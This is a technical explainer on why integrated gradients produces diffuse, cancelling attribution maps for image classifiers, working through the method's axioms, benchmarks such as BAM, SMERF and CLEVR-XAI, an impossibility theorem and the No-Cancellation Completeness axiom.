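# Why integrated gradients gives diffuse attribution maps for images: cancellation, unimportant pixels and false positives

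## What does integrated gradients compute, and what do its maps of images look like?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. It gives each part of the input a positive or negative score for its contribution to that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on two image models, two text models and a chemistry model. In an image the parts are pixels, and their scores, called attributions, can be drawn as a second image called an attribution map. Developers use these maps to check what a network responds to, for instance whether a classifier that names a bird correctly relies on the bird or on the branch under it. Maps of photographs are often hard to read because high scores appear far from the object and positive and negative scores are mixed together.

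### The gradient of a class score

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, so the network turns about 150,000 numbers into one score per class. These raw scores are called logits, and a last step, softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Explaining a prediction means picking one class and treating the network as a function F that outputs only that class's number. Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability as this number, while others use the logit or the logarithm of the probability. The formulas below are the same in each case.

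The gradient of F with respect to a pixel is the rate at which F changes when that pixel's value rises slightly and all the others stay fixed. Scoring pixels by their gradients at the photograph itself, even multiplied by the pixel values, can miss pixels that matter, because F may be flat at that point. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

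### The formula

IG gets round the flat spot by looking at gradients along a whole series of images. The series starts at a baseline, a reference image meant to contain no signal (usually a black one), and runs in a straight line to the photograph:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline, and i is the pixel being scored. The image at fraction α of the way along the path is x′ + α(x − x′), which with a black baseline is the photograph dimmed to α of its brightness. The integral is the average gradient of F with respect to pixel i over all the images on the path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to photograph. Their product is an amount of change in the same units as F. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of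 the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in f. A pixel with the same value in both images always scores zero because the factor in front is zero, so every black pixel scores zero under a black baseline.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

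Each step requires one gradient computation, which gives the gradients of all pixels at once. In Sundararajan and colleagues' experience, 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For a colour image, the formula scores each colour value separately, and the map shows the sum of each pixel's three scores.

### Completeness and the dummy property

The scores of all pixels add up to the output at the photograph minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it follows in two steps. Write g(α) for the output at fraction α of the path. As α grows, every pixel moves at once, and the chain rule splits the resulting change in output into one term per pixel:

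$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term becomes exactly the IG score of its pixel. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The argument holds only if F has a gradient at almost every point of the path, which the kinks in a ReLU network rarely prevent. The result can also be used to check the number of steps, which is too small if the computed scores don't add up to the difference in outputs.

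*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) bases the meaning of a score on completeness. The size of a score is the amount of change in F that IG assigns to the pixel, and the sign shows whether that change is an increase or a decrease. Both are relative to the baseline, which cannot be dropped. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a function that returns the same non-zero constant for every image. No pixel affects the constant, so every score must be zero, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to the constant.

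Any smooth path from the baseline to the photograph, straight or curved, gives the same total, so completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the pixels. Methods that use such a path are called path methods. If F is a probability, the signed total cannot exceed 1, however many pixels the image has, but the sum of the absolute values has no such limit.

The dummy property is that a pixel scores zero if F does not depend on it at all. The gradient of F with respect to that pixel is zero at every image, so the integral and the sum over steps are both zero, however many steps are used.

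Sundararajan and colleagues set out further properties of IG as axioms. The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the models' scores (linearity). Two networks that compute the same function in different ways get equal scores (implementation invariance), and so do two pixels with equal values that play interchangeable roles in F (symmetry). Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy linearity, implementation invariance, completeness and the dummy property together. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from economics, where it is used to divide a shared cost among users. The theorem covers only functions that never decrease, but a classifier's output can fall as a pixel brightens. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the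 claim by adding the axiom that no score may be negative if no pixel's move from baseline to photograph can lower the output. IG satisfies this axiom. A negative IG score means that, at some point on the path, moving that pixel towards its final value lowers the model's output.

### An example with two pixels

If F = x₁ · x₂, and both pixels are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image, integrated gradients gives each pixel a score of 0.5. Changing only one pixel leaves F at 0, since F(1, 0) and F(0, 1) are both zero. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the straight path. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives 0.5. The calculation for x₂ is the same, and the two scores add up to F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1. With the sum over 20 steps, each pixel would get 0.525, which makes the total 5% too high. With 300 steps, each gets about 0.502.

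IG splits a joint effect among the pixels that produce it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that when F is a product of powers of pixel values, measured from the baseline, each pixel's share is proportional to its exponent. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, the first pixel gets 100/101 of the total.

Other paths divide the same total differently. If x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ stays at 0, the output does not change, so x₁ scores 0. Raising x₂ to 1 then gives x₂ the whole score of 1. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a path that doubles back can give a pixel a negative score even when raising a pixel never lowers F. Suppose the path circles the unit square n times, each time raising x₂, raising x₁, lowering x₂ and lowering x₁, before it runs straight to (1, 1). Each circuit adds 1 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 1 from the score of x₂, so the final scores are 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n. After a thousand circuits they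 are 1000.5 and −999.5, which still sum to 1, as completeness requires. IG's straight path never loops, but it can also produce large scores of opposite sign if the model's gradients have opposite signs.

### Three complaints about the maps

On GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues found that IG brought out the distinctive features of an image better than the gradient at the photograph multiplied by the pixel values. But IG maps can still be noisy. The opening figure of *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a house finch and its IG map for the class "house finch", computed with a black baseline. The map has attributions on the bird but also substantial noise, much more than the neighbouring map from Guided IG, a variant that uses a different path. "Noise"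 is the usual word for the faults in such a map, and it covers three separate complaints.

One complaint about these maps is that they are diffuse, meaning that the absolute attribution is spread over many scattered pixels, and even the object looks like a cloud of dots. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, describe a "characteristic speckled noise pattern" and show it on a photograph of a flat-coated retriever. Not every IG map has this pattern. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the attribution was concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. A diffuse map is also not necessarily wrong, since a network may well use texture from all over an image.

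Another complaint is that high scores appear in regions that seem unrelated to the predicted class, such as the background behind the finch. A map can have this fault without being diffuse if its high scores are concentrated in the wrong place. But calling a region irrelevant assumes a view of what the network should use, and that view usually comes from a person looking at the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues caution against relying on it. In their map of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf under the insect also receives attribution, and they think an object's surroundings may sometimes contribute to the prediction.

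IG can also assign large scores of opposite sign that offset each other. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, demonstrate this on a small network that separates two crescents of points in a plane. The network's output is almost constant within each crescent, away from the boundary between the two, so they expect similar scores for all those points. For some of them, IG instead gives one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative one. The scores still add up to the correct total, but Salek and Enguehard consider them misleading individually. This two-coordinate example doesn't show how common the problem is in photographs, and negative scores can be informative. In the retina map, the inside of a lesion scored negative and its rim positive, which Sundararajan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network responds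 to the lesion's edge.

A method can do well in one of these respects and less well in another. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) claims that the main advantage of its own variant, Reveal-IG, is that the signs of its attributions match more closely which parts of the image support the class and which count against it. It reports that a competing method has the best localization on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

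These problems persist with newer networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, still report IG as noisy, by a measure they adapted, in a comparison on three convolutional networks and three transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches).

### What "unimportant" can mean

The main criticism of integrated gradients, as Kapishnikov and colleagues state it, is that a pixel that contributes nothing to the output can still get a nonzero score. Whether that is an error depends on how "contributes nothing" is defined.

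In the strictest sense, a pixel is unimportant if changing it never alters the output of F, in any image. The dummy property guarantees that such a pixel gets a score of exactly zero, so IG cannot produce a false positive in this sense. The criticism that IG produces false positives must therefore rely on a different sense of "unimportant".

An unimportant pixel can also be defined more loosely, as one whose removal leaves the output unchanged. IG can disagree with this test in both directions. Let F be x₁ + x₂ capped at 1, with both pixels going from 0 to 1. The output reaches its cap halfway along the path, and each pixel scores 0.5. Yet setting either one back to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither pixel matters by the removal test, although removing both takes the output to 0. Now let F be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and let the image be (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues use this function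 to show that IG gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the path. The second pixel scores zero, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The removal test is harder to interpret on real photographs, because a removed pixel has to be replaced with something. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the class score may then drop simply because the network was never trained on such an image.

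On the third reading, which is statistical, the pixel carries no information about the class. Suppose x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is a signal that differs between classes and n is random interference. x₂ alone does not help predict the class, but a good model would still compute x₁ − x₂, because the difference is s. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. From a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ the score s + n and x₂ the score −n. If the interference is strong, both scores are large and mostly cancel. The score of x₂ correctly describes what the model computes, but it is a false positive for someone who wants to know which pixels carry information about the class.

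## Are the scattered high scores errors, or does the model use those pixels?

A scattered map can be exactly right. For example, the model F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient with respect to pixel i is wᵢ at every image, so with a black baseline IG gives that pixel the score wᵢxᵢ, which is the amount F loses if the pixel turns black. If the weights are small and have mixed signs, the map shows scattered positive and negative scores that correctly measure each pixel's effect on F.

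Image networks also use pixels outside the object they name. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites examples of classifiers that failed to recognize a cow on a beach and that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. A correct attribution map for the hillside image has to give the grass high scores.

### Why an outline of the object cannot decide it

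Many evaluations compare the map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. Intersection over union keeps only the highest-scoring pixels and divides the area they share with the outline by the total area the two cover.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, object that such comparisons confuse the correctness of the explanation with that of the model. Suppose a network detects baseball bats by looking for a hitter and a glove. The correct map highlights the hitter and the glove, so it would be scored as wrong against an outline of the bat. Yet people draw these maps partly to catch such networks. Arras and colleagues add that always pointing at the centre of the photograph does well in the pointing game, and that intersection over union favours maps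 that fill the whole object, even if the network relies on only part of it.

Their own benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, uses computer-rendered scenes of three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The grey surface carries no information, the question determines which object matters, and the rendering software supplies an exact mask of that object. Arras and colleagues compute mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls inside the mask, and rank accuracy, the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a mask of K pixels. Neither measure requires a map to fill the object.

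With this design, high scores on the background can't be explained by the model using those pixels, but it is less certain that scores on the other objects are errors. A network may have to rule those objects out to find the tiny cyan sphere, in which case some score on them is correct. For the benchmark's 100,000 more complex questions, which involve counting and comparing, Arras and colleagues concede that there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, and they supply several masks for each question, from narrow to inclusive.

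### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion and insertion tests measure how the network responds, without using outlines. A deletion test starts with the full photograph and a ranking of its pixels by score. The tester blanks out the highest-scoring pixels, runs the network again, blanks out the next batch, and so on, recording the class probability each time. The result is usually the area under the curve of these probabilities. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

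False positives at the top of the ranking produce a flat stretch at the start of the deletion curve, but pixels that the model uses can produce one too. The two pixels whose sum is capped at 1 are an example, since removing either one alone changes nothing. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out more generally that removal tests assume a single set of important pixels, whereas a model may have several.

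Sundararajan and colleagues raised the better-known objection that the probability may drop only because the network never saw such damaged images in training. This could affect diffuse maps in particular, because blanking out the top pixels of a scattered map leaves dots across the photograph, while doing the same with a compact map leaves a single hole. A network may react differently to dots and holes, regardless of how important the blanked-out pixels were.

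Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to meet this objection with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). ROAR ranks each image's pixels with the attribution method, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced. Neither IG nor plain gradients did better than a random ranking.

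Yang and Kim reply that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain, and Arras and colleagues make the same point. Suppose the original network recognizes a bird by its beak, and IG correctly marks the beak. If the beaks are removed from all the images, a new network can learn to use the wings instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so IG scores poorly even though its map was correct. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the data, so IG's ROAR score is weak evidence of which pixels the original network used.

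### Objects pasted into scenes

Judging the original network's attribution maps on undamaged images requires knowing in advance what that network uses. Yang and Kim built a benchmark called BAM for this purpose. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them at random places into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

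Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the objects don't help identify the scene. Yang and Kim checked that the scene network had learned this. Its accuracy was 94.0% with the objects and 95.5% without them. When only the objects were left, on a grey background, accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the level of guessing.

In BAM, Yang and Kim drop the negative scores and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. All three of its measures then use the average score inside the object's region.

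- The **model contrast score** is the region's average in the object network minus its average in the scene network. It should be high.
- The **input dependence rate** uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of images in which the region scores lower with the object pasted in than with the original scene showing. The remaining images are false positives, and a randomly chosen region gets about 50%.
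- The **input independence rate** uses a patch that looks like a dog but that an optimizer has adjusted until the network's logits barely change when it is added. The rate is the percentage of images in which adding the patch changes the region's average score by less than 10%. Here too, the remainder counts as false positives.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, had the lowest false-positive rates on both measures. Most of the other methods, in over 80% of the images, scored the dog patch much higher than the scene it covered, and the dog stands out in IG's map. On model contrast, Grad-CAM was the best of the methods that score pixels, but plain gradients did poorly.

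In a further experiment, Yang and Kim varied how much the network relied on a dog. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy on those images from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in reliance, while IG's changed far less.

The dog patch result is weaker evidence against IG than it seems. Since the output is nearly the same with and without the patch, completeness keeps the sum of all IG scores nearly the same too. Any rise in the positive scores must be offset somewhere, possibly within the patch itself, but Yang and Kim discarded the negative scores. The optimization also favored large pixel changes with a small net effect on the output, so the patch may well contain pixels to which the network responds strongly in opposite directions.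 Yang and Kim's explanation is that IG multiplies by each pixel's change from the baseline, so a visible object tends to show up in the map whether or not it matters.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM also score better than IG on the input dependence rate, which does not rely on an optimized patch. Even in this test, a network may use an uninformative object as a suppressor.

### Letters and boxes

BAM's networks need only one part of the image, the object or the scene. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar designed SMERF for networks that combine several parts. Its images are 64-by-64-pixel black squares with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The labels follow a fixed rule. If a network labels new images almost perfectly for every combination of objects the rule covers, the experimenters conclude that it has learned the rule, so they know which objects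 should score highly.

Two of the seven rules depend on one object, such as whether the large box is present, and the other five depend on several. For each map, Kim and colleagues calculate the shares of the total attribution on relevant and irrelevant objects. A map succeeds if the relevant objects receive more than half of the total, and fails if the irrelevant ones receive more than the relevant ones.

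IG was among the better methods. On average, the share of its attribution on relevant objects was above one half for the single-object rules and only just reached one half for the more complex rules. Grad-CAM also passed on the single-object rules but dropped further on the complex ones, and plain gradients did badly on both. For all methods, the share on relevant objects fell as the number of objects in the image grew, even when the rule stayed the same. IG's maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them.

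One of the complex rules shows how this can happen. When there is no small box, the label is 1 for a letter B without a large box, and 0 whenever the large box is present. If we treat the letter and the large box as single pixels b and x, each 0 or 1, the rule is F = b(1 − x). When both are present, F is 0 and removing the letter doesn't change it, so SMERF counts the letter as irrelevant. But IG from a black baseline gives the letter a nonzero score. Along the path, the gradient with respect to b is 1 − x, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½, and the gradient with respect to x is −b, which averages −½. The letter therefore scores +½ and the box −½, so the letter gets half of the absolute attribution.

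The letter's score is a false positive by the removal test, but it follows from the formula, because the letter raises the output while the box is still dim. Real networks may behave differently from F on dimmed images. SMERF does not check this, because it tests their accuracy only at full brightness.

### A network built by hand

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand, so they didn't have to work out what a trained network had learned. Their network recognizes classes by which patterns appear at which positions, and they derived each pixel's contribution from the weights. Here, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that contribute, and recall is the share of contributing pixels that the map highlights. Rank accuracy is the measure from CLEVR-XAI.

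| Method | Precision | Recall | Rank accuracy | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| RISE | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Measured by precision, 7% of the pixels that IG highlights are false positives, compared with 51% for plain gradients. But the two methods have similar rank accuracies, so they hardly differ in their highest-scoring pixels, and the extra false positives of plain gradients are further down the ranking. Grad-CAM does badly because it highlights a pattern wherever it occurs, including positions that the network doesn't use.

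The table also gives a reason to distrust deletion and insertion scores. RISE, which scores pixels by covering the image with random masks, matches IG on deletion and beats it on insertion, yet only a fifth of its top pixels are correct. Brandt and colleagues suspect an unexplained offset in its maps. Across the 14 methods they tried, deletion scores range only from 0.13 to 0.18, while precision ranges from 0.01 to 0.93.

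IG scores highly partly because of how this test is designed. For a pattern that counts towards the class, the reference answer is the weight multiplied by the pixel value, which resembles IG's formula with a black baseline. Brandt and colleagues caution that darkening the pixels, as IG does, is ideal for classes defined by the presence of a pattern but unsuited to classes defined by an absence. No method fully explained the classes defined by an absence.

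With trained networks, it is again hard to tell whether high scores on irrelevant inputs are errors. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) shows this with artificial data that were not images. Each of the 1,000 data points had up to 2,048 inputs, of which only a few determined the class and the rest were random decoys. When the class depended on whether two inputs fell on a ring, IG ranked on average 24.2% of the relevant inputs at the top, and plain gradients ranked 25.8%. In a task based on exclusive-or, the figures were 53.0% and 53.8%. But on the ring task with more than 32 inputs, the network's predictions were close to guessing. Passemiers and colleagues point out that if a network has learned from decoys, any method that explains it will necessarily give them high scores, so the false positives may come from the network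 rather than the attribution method.

### An impossibility theorem

A mathematical result limits what anyone can infer from a single score, even a perfectly computed one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output reacts to small changes in one pixel. The user might look at the pixel's score and decide whether the output is sensitive to it. Let the specificity of this decision rule be its chance of being right when the output does not react, and let its sensitivity be its chance of being right when the output does. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. For every method that is complete and linear, which includes IG, and for every such rule,

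$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, each pixel gets the score its own function would give it.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the pixel's baseline value must lie outside the range of small changes being considered, as it does with a black baseline unless the pixel is nearly black. Second, the model class must include models that combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

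The proof constructs models that behave differently near the photograph but in which the pixel has the same score. Suppose the pixel is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, and the changes of interest are at most 0.1. Model A's output rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.9, then stays at 0.5. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.6 over the same range, then falls, passing through 0.5 when the pixel is 1. By completeness, the pixel's score is 0.5 in both models, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart, even though brightening the pixel slightly lowers B's output and leaves A's unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same is possible for any score and any pair of local behaviours.

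Both scores correctly describe the change from the baseline, since both outputs rise by 0.5. The theorem concerns a different use of the scores and covers only the worst case. It does not show that trained networks resemble models A and B, or how often users are misled. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address the question of frequency for a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 have different signs in a quarter to a half of cases.

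Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on three collections of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. IG was close to guessing, both on whether the output was sensitive to a pixel and on whether brightening or darkening it would raise the output more. All the other methods were also close to guessing, including plain gradients, which are not complete and are not covered by the theorem. Completeness alone therefore cannot explain the failure on images. Changing the pixels and running the network many times does work reliably. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of sensitive cases with no false alarms.

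### What the tests establish about false positives

Plain gradients produce fewer false positives than IG in BAM but more in SMERF and the hand-built network, so these tests don't show which method is better in general. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the backgrounds. BAM's scenes are photographs, while SMERF's background is black, so IG with a black baseline gives it a score of zero. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball stadiums behind SMERF's letters and boxes, the worst-case results of every method fell far below one half, even for the single-object rules.

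BAM and SMERF show that IG can give high scores to objects that can be removed without changing the prediction, in networks whose behaviour the experimenters had checked. These scores are false positives by the removal test. However, neither experiment rules out that the network responds to those objects somewhere on IG's path, and the formula can produce such scores even when calculated correctly. These tests don't measure how much of the scatter is false on an ordinary photograph, where nobody knows which pixels the network uses.

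## How can large pixel scores cancel out in the sum?

Completeness does not limit the size of any one score. If a model's class probability is 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for the photograph, the scores must add up to 0.8. Two pixels with scores of 0.5 and 0.3 satisfy this, and so do two pixels with scores of 100.8 and −100. Banning negative scores would not solve the problem, because completeness requires them when a classifier's output is lower for the photograph than for the baseline, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out.

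### The cancellation ratio

The cancellation ratio measures how much offsetting a map contains. It is the sum of the absolute scores divided by the absolute value of their signed sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{IG}_i(x)|}{\left|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\right|} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{IG}_i(x)|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}$$

The two forms are equal because of completeness. R is 1 if all the non-zero scores have the same sign, and larger if the signs are mixed. For the scores 100.8 and −100, R is 200.8/0.8, or 251. If the output is the same at the baseline and the photograph, the denominator is zero and R is undefined.

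Tiny scores can produce a high ratio if there are enough of them. Suppose each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph scores either +0.001 or −0.001, independently and with equal probability. The absolute scores add up to about 50. The signed sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √50,176 = 0.224. A typical signed sum is therefore about 0.22 in size, which makes R about 50/0.22, or roughly 224. A change of 0.22 in a class probability is unremarkable, and you couldn't tell from it that the absolute scores add up to more than 200 times as much.

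If the signs are random, the absolute total grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the typical size of the signed sum grows only with the square root of that number. Doubling the width and height of the image therefore doubles the ratio of the absolute total to the signed sum, so ratios are comparable only between maps of the same resolution. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters, and their ratios may be much higher or lower than random signs would give.

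### How absolute values turn offsetting scores into importance

If 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels belong to an object and each scores +0.0009, together they add 0.9 to the output. The other 49,176 pixels each score +0.001 or −0.001 at random, so their sum is typically about +0.22 or −0.22. The object accounts for most of the change in output but only 1.8% of the total absolute attribution.

Ranking the pixels by absolute value puts every background pixel above every object pixel. A pixel with a score of +0.001 and its neighbour with −0.001 both rank as important, even though their scores sum to zero. Dropping the negative scores removes about half of the background pixels but still leaves some 24,600 ranked above the object.

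Summing the signed scores by region makes the object visible again. A block of 10 by 10 pixels on the object sums to 0.09, while a block on the background typically sums to about 0.01, positive or negative. This works because the background scores offset each other within each block. It would not work if they had the same sign over large patches.

Researchers often use the absolute values of scores, both to display attribution maps and to test them. For example, Salek and Enguehard mask the pixels with the highest absolute scores when they compare methods on photographs. Such a test may remove pixels with offsetting positive and negative scores together and so change the output very little, even if each score is correct for its pixel.

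### Cancellation along the path of one pixel

In these examples, the scores of different pixels cancel in the sum, so the large scores remain visible on the map. Cancellation can also happen inside the integral for a single pixel, which can make an important pixel disappear from the map.

In a one-pixel model with F(x) = 4x(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The gradient, 4 − 8x, contributes +1 over the first half of this path and −1 over the second, so the IG score is zero. Yet the model is sensitive to the pixel at x = 1, where the gradient is −4 and darkening the pixel to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Any other path from 0 to 1 would also give a score of zero, because completeness requires a single pixel's score to equal F(1) − F(0).

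The dummy property therefore works in only one direction, and a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the pixel. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) note in *Null importance* that IG can be zero for a feature the model depends on, because signed derivatives along the path cancel.

Two inequalities separate the kinds of cancellation:

$$|F(x) - F(x')| \;\le\; \sum_i |\mathrm{IG}_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_i |x_i - x'_i| \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right| d\alpha$$

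The integral uses the gradients at the images along the path. Cancellation across pixels causes the difference between the left and middle quantities, and cancellation along the paths of individual pixels causes the difference between the middle and right ones. For F = 4x(1 − x), the three quantities are 0, 0 and 2.

Only cancellation across pixels leaves offsetting scores on the map, so only this kind is relevant to diffuse maps. It can be severe on the part of the path where the output barely changes, because the pixels' contributions at each step there must sum to nearly zero, however large each one is.

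### No-Cancellation Completeness

Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom that forbids cancellation across pixels. They called it Strong Completeness in 2025 and renamed it No-Cancellation Completeness (NCC) in a 2026 revision. It requires the absolute scores, as well as the signed ones, to add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')|$$

Here Aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. The axiom requires the cancellation ratio to be 1 whenever the output changes and every score to be zero when it does not.

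Salek and Enguehard developed Geodesic IG to address the offsetting scores that IG produces on the network with two crescents of points. They call these scores artefacts and attribute them to IG's straight path, which doesn't account for the high gradients at the boundary between the crescents. Geodesic IG bends the path to avoid regions of high gradient or cross them quickly.

A formula shows how a boundary can produce large scores. Suppose the output depends on the two coordinates only through w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is roughly true near a short piece of any smooth boundary. IG then gives coordinate i the score

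$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{w_i\,\Delta x_i}{w_1\,\Delta x_1 + w_2\,\Delta x_2}\,\big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

where Δxᵢ is the coordinate's change from the baseline. If the weights are 1 and −0.9 and both coordinates rise by 1, the denominator is only 0.1. An output change of 1 then splits into scores of 10 and −9. The denominator is small because the path runs almost parallel to the boundary, and the scores grow without limit as the angle between them shrinks.

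Salek and Enguehard generated 10,000 crescent points and trained the network on 8,000 of them to test the methods. They ranked points by the sum of the absolute values of their two scores and measured purity, the share of the top half that the network assigns to class 1. The network's output for class 1 is near zero at the baseline, so points in that class should have the highest sums. They repeated the test with noise in the points ranging from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.65, and reported the area under the purity curve.

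The nearest-neighbour version of Geodesic IG scored 0.531, compared with 0.487 for IG and 0.299 for random scores. These figures are areas under the purity curve over a noise range 0.6 wide, so dividing by 0.6 gives average purities of about 0.89, 0.81 and 0.50. Occlusion, which removes inputs and records the change in output, came second with 0.520. The version of Geodesic IG intended for larger networks scored 0.504.

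This test favours any method that satisfies NCC. Under NCC, a point's absolute scores add up to the change in output, so ranking points by that sum is the same as ranking them by the model's output. A method that gave the whole change to the first coordinate for every point would do just as well. High purity shows that the scores do not cancel, but it is not evidence that they are split correctly between the two coordinates.

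### A counterexample to the NCC theorem

Salek and Enguehard's main theoretical claim is that a path method satisfies NCC if and only if its path is a geodesic, a shortest path under a distance derived from the model. This distance uses the matrix ∇F ∇Fᵀ, where ∇F is the list of all the gradients. The length of a small step is how much it changes the output, so the length of a path is the sum of all the rises and falls in the output along it. No path can be shorter than |F(x) − F(x′)|, and every path along which the output never reverses direction has exactly this length.

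The claim fails for F = 2x₁ − x₂ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradients are 2 and −1 everywhere. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) gives a short proof that, for a linear function, each input's score is its weight times its change on every path, so the scores here are always 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies NCC. The straight path is still a shortest path, because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it, which gives the minimum length of 1.

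The converse also fails. If F = x₁ + x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and 1, so every path satisfies NCC. Even a path that overshoots to (2, 2) and comes back satisfies it, although its length is 6 and the shortest path has length 2.

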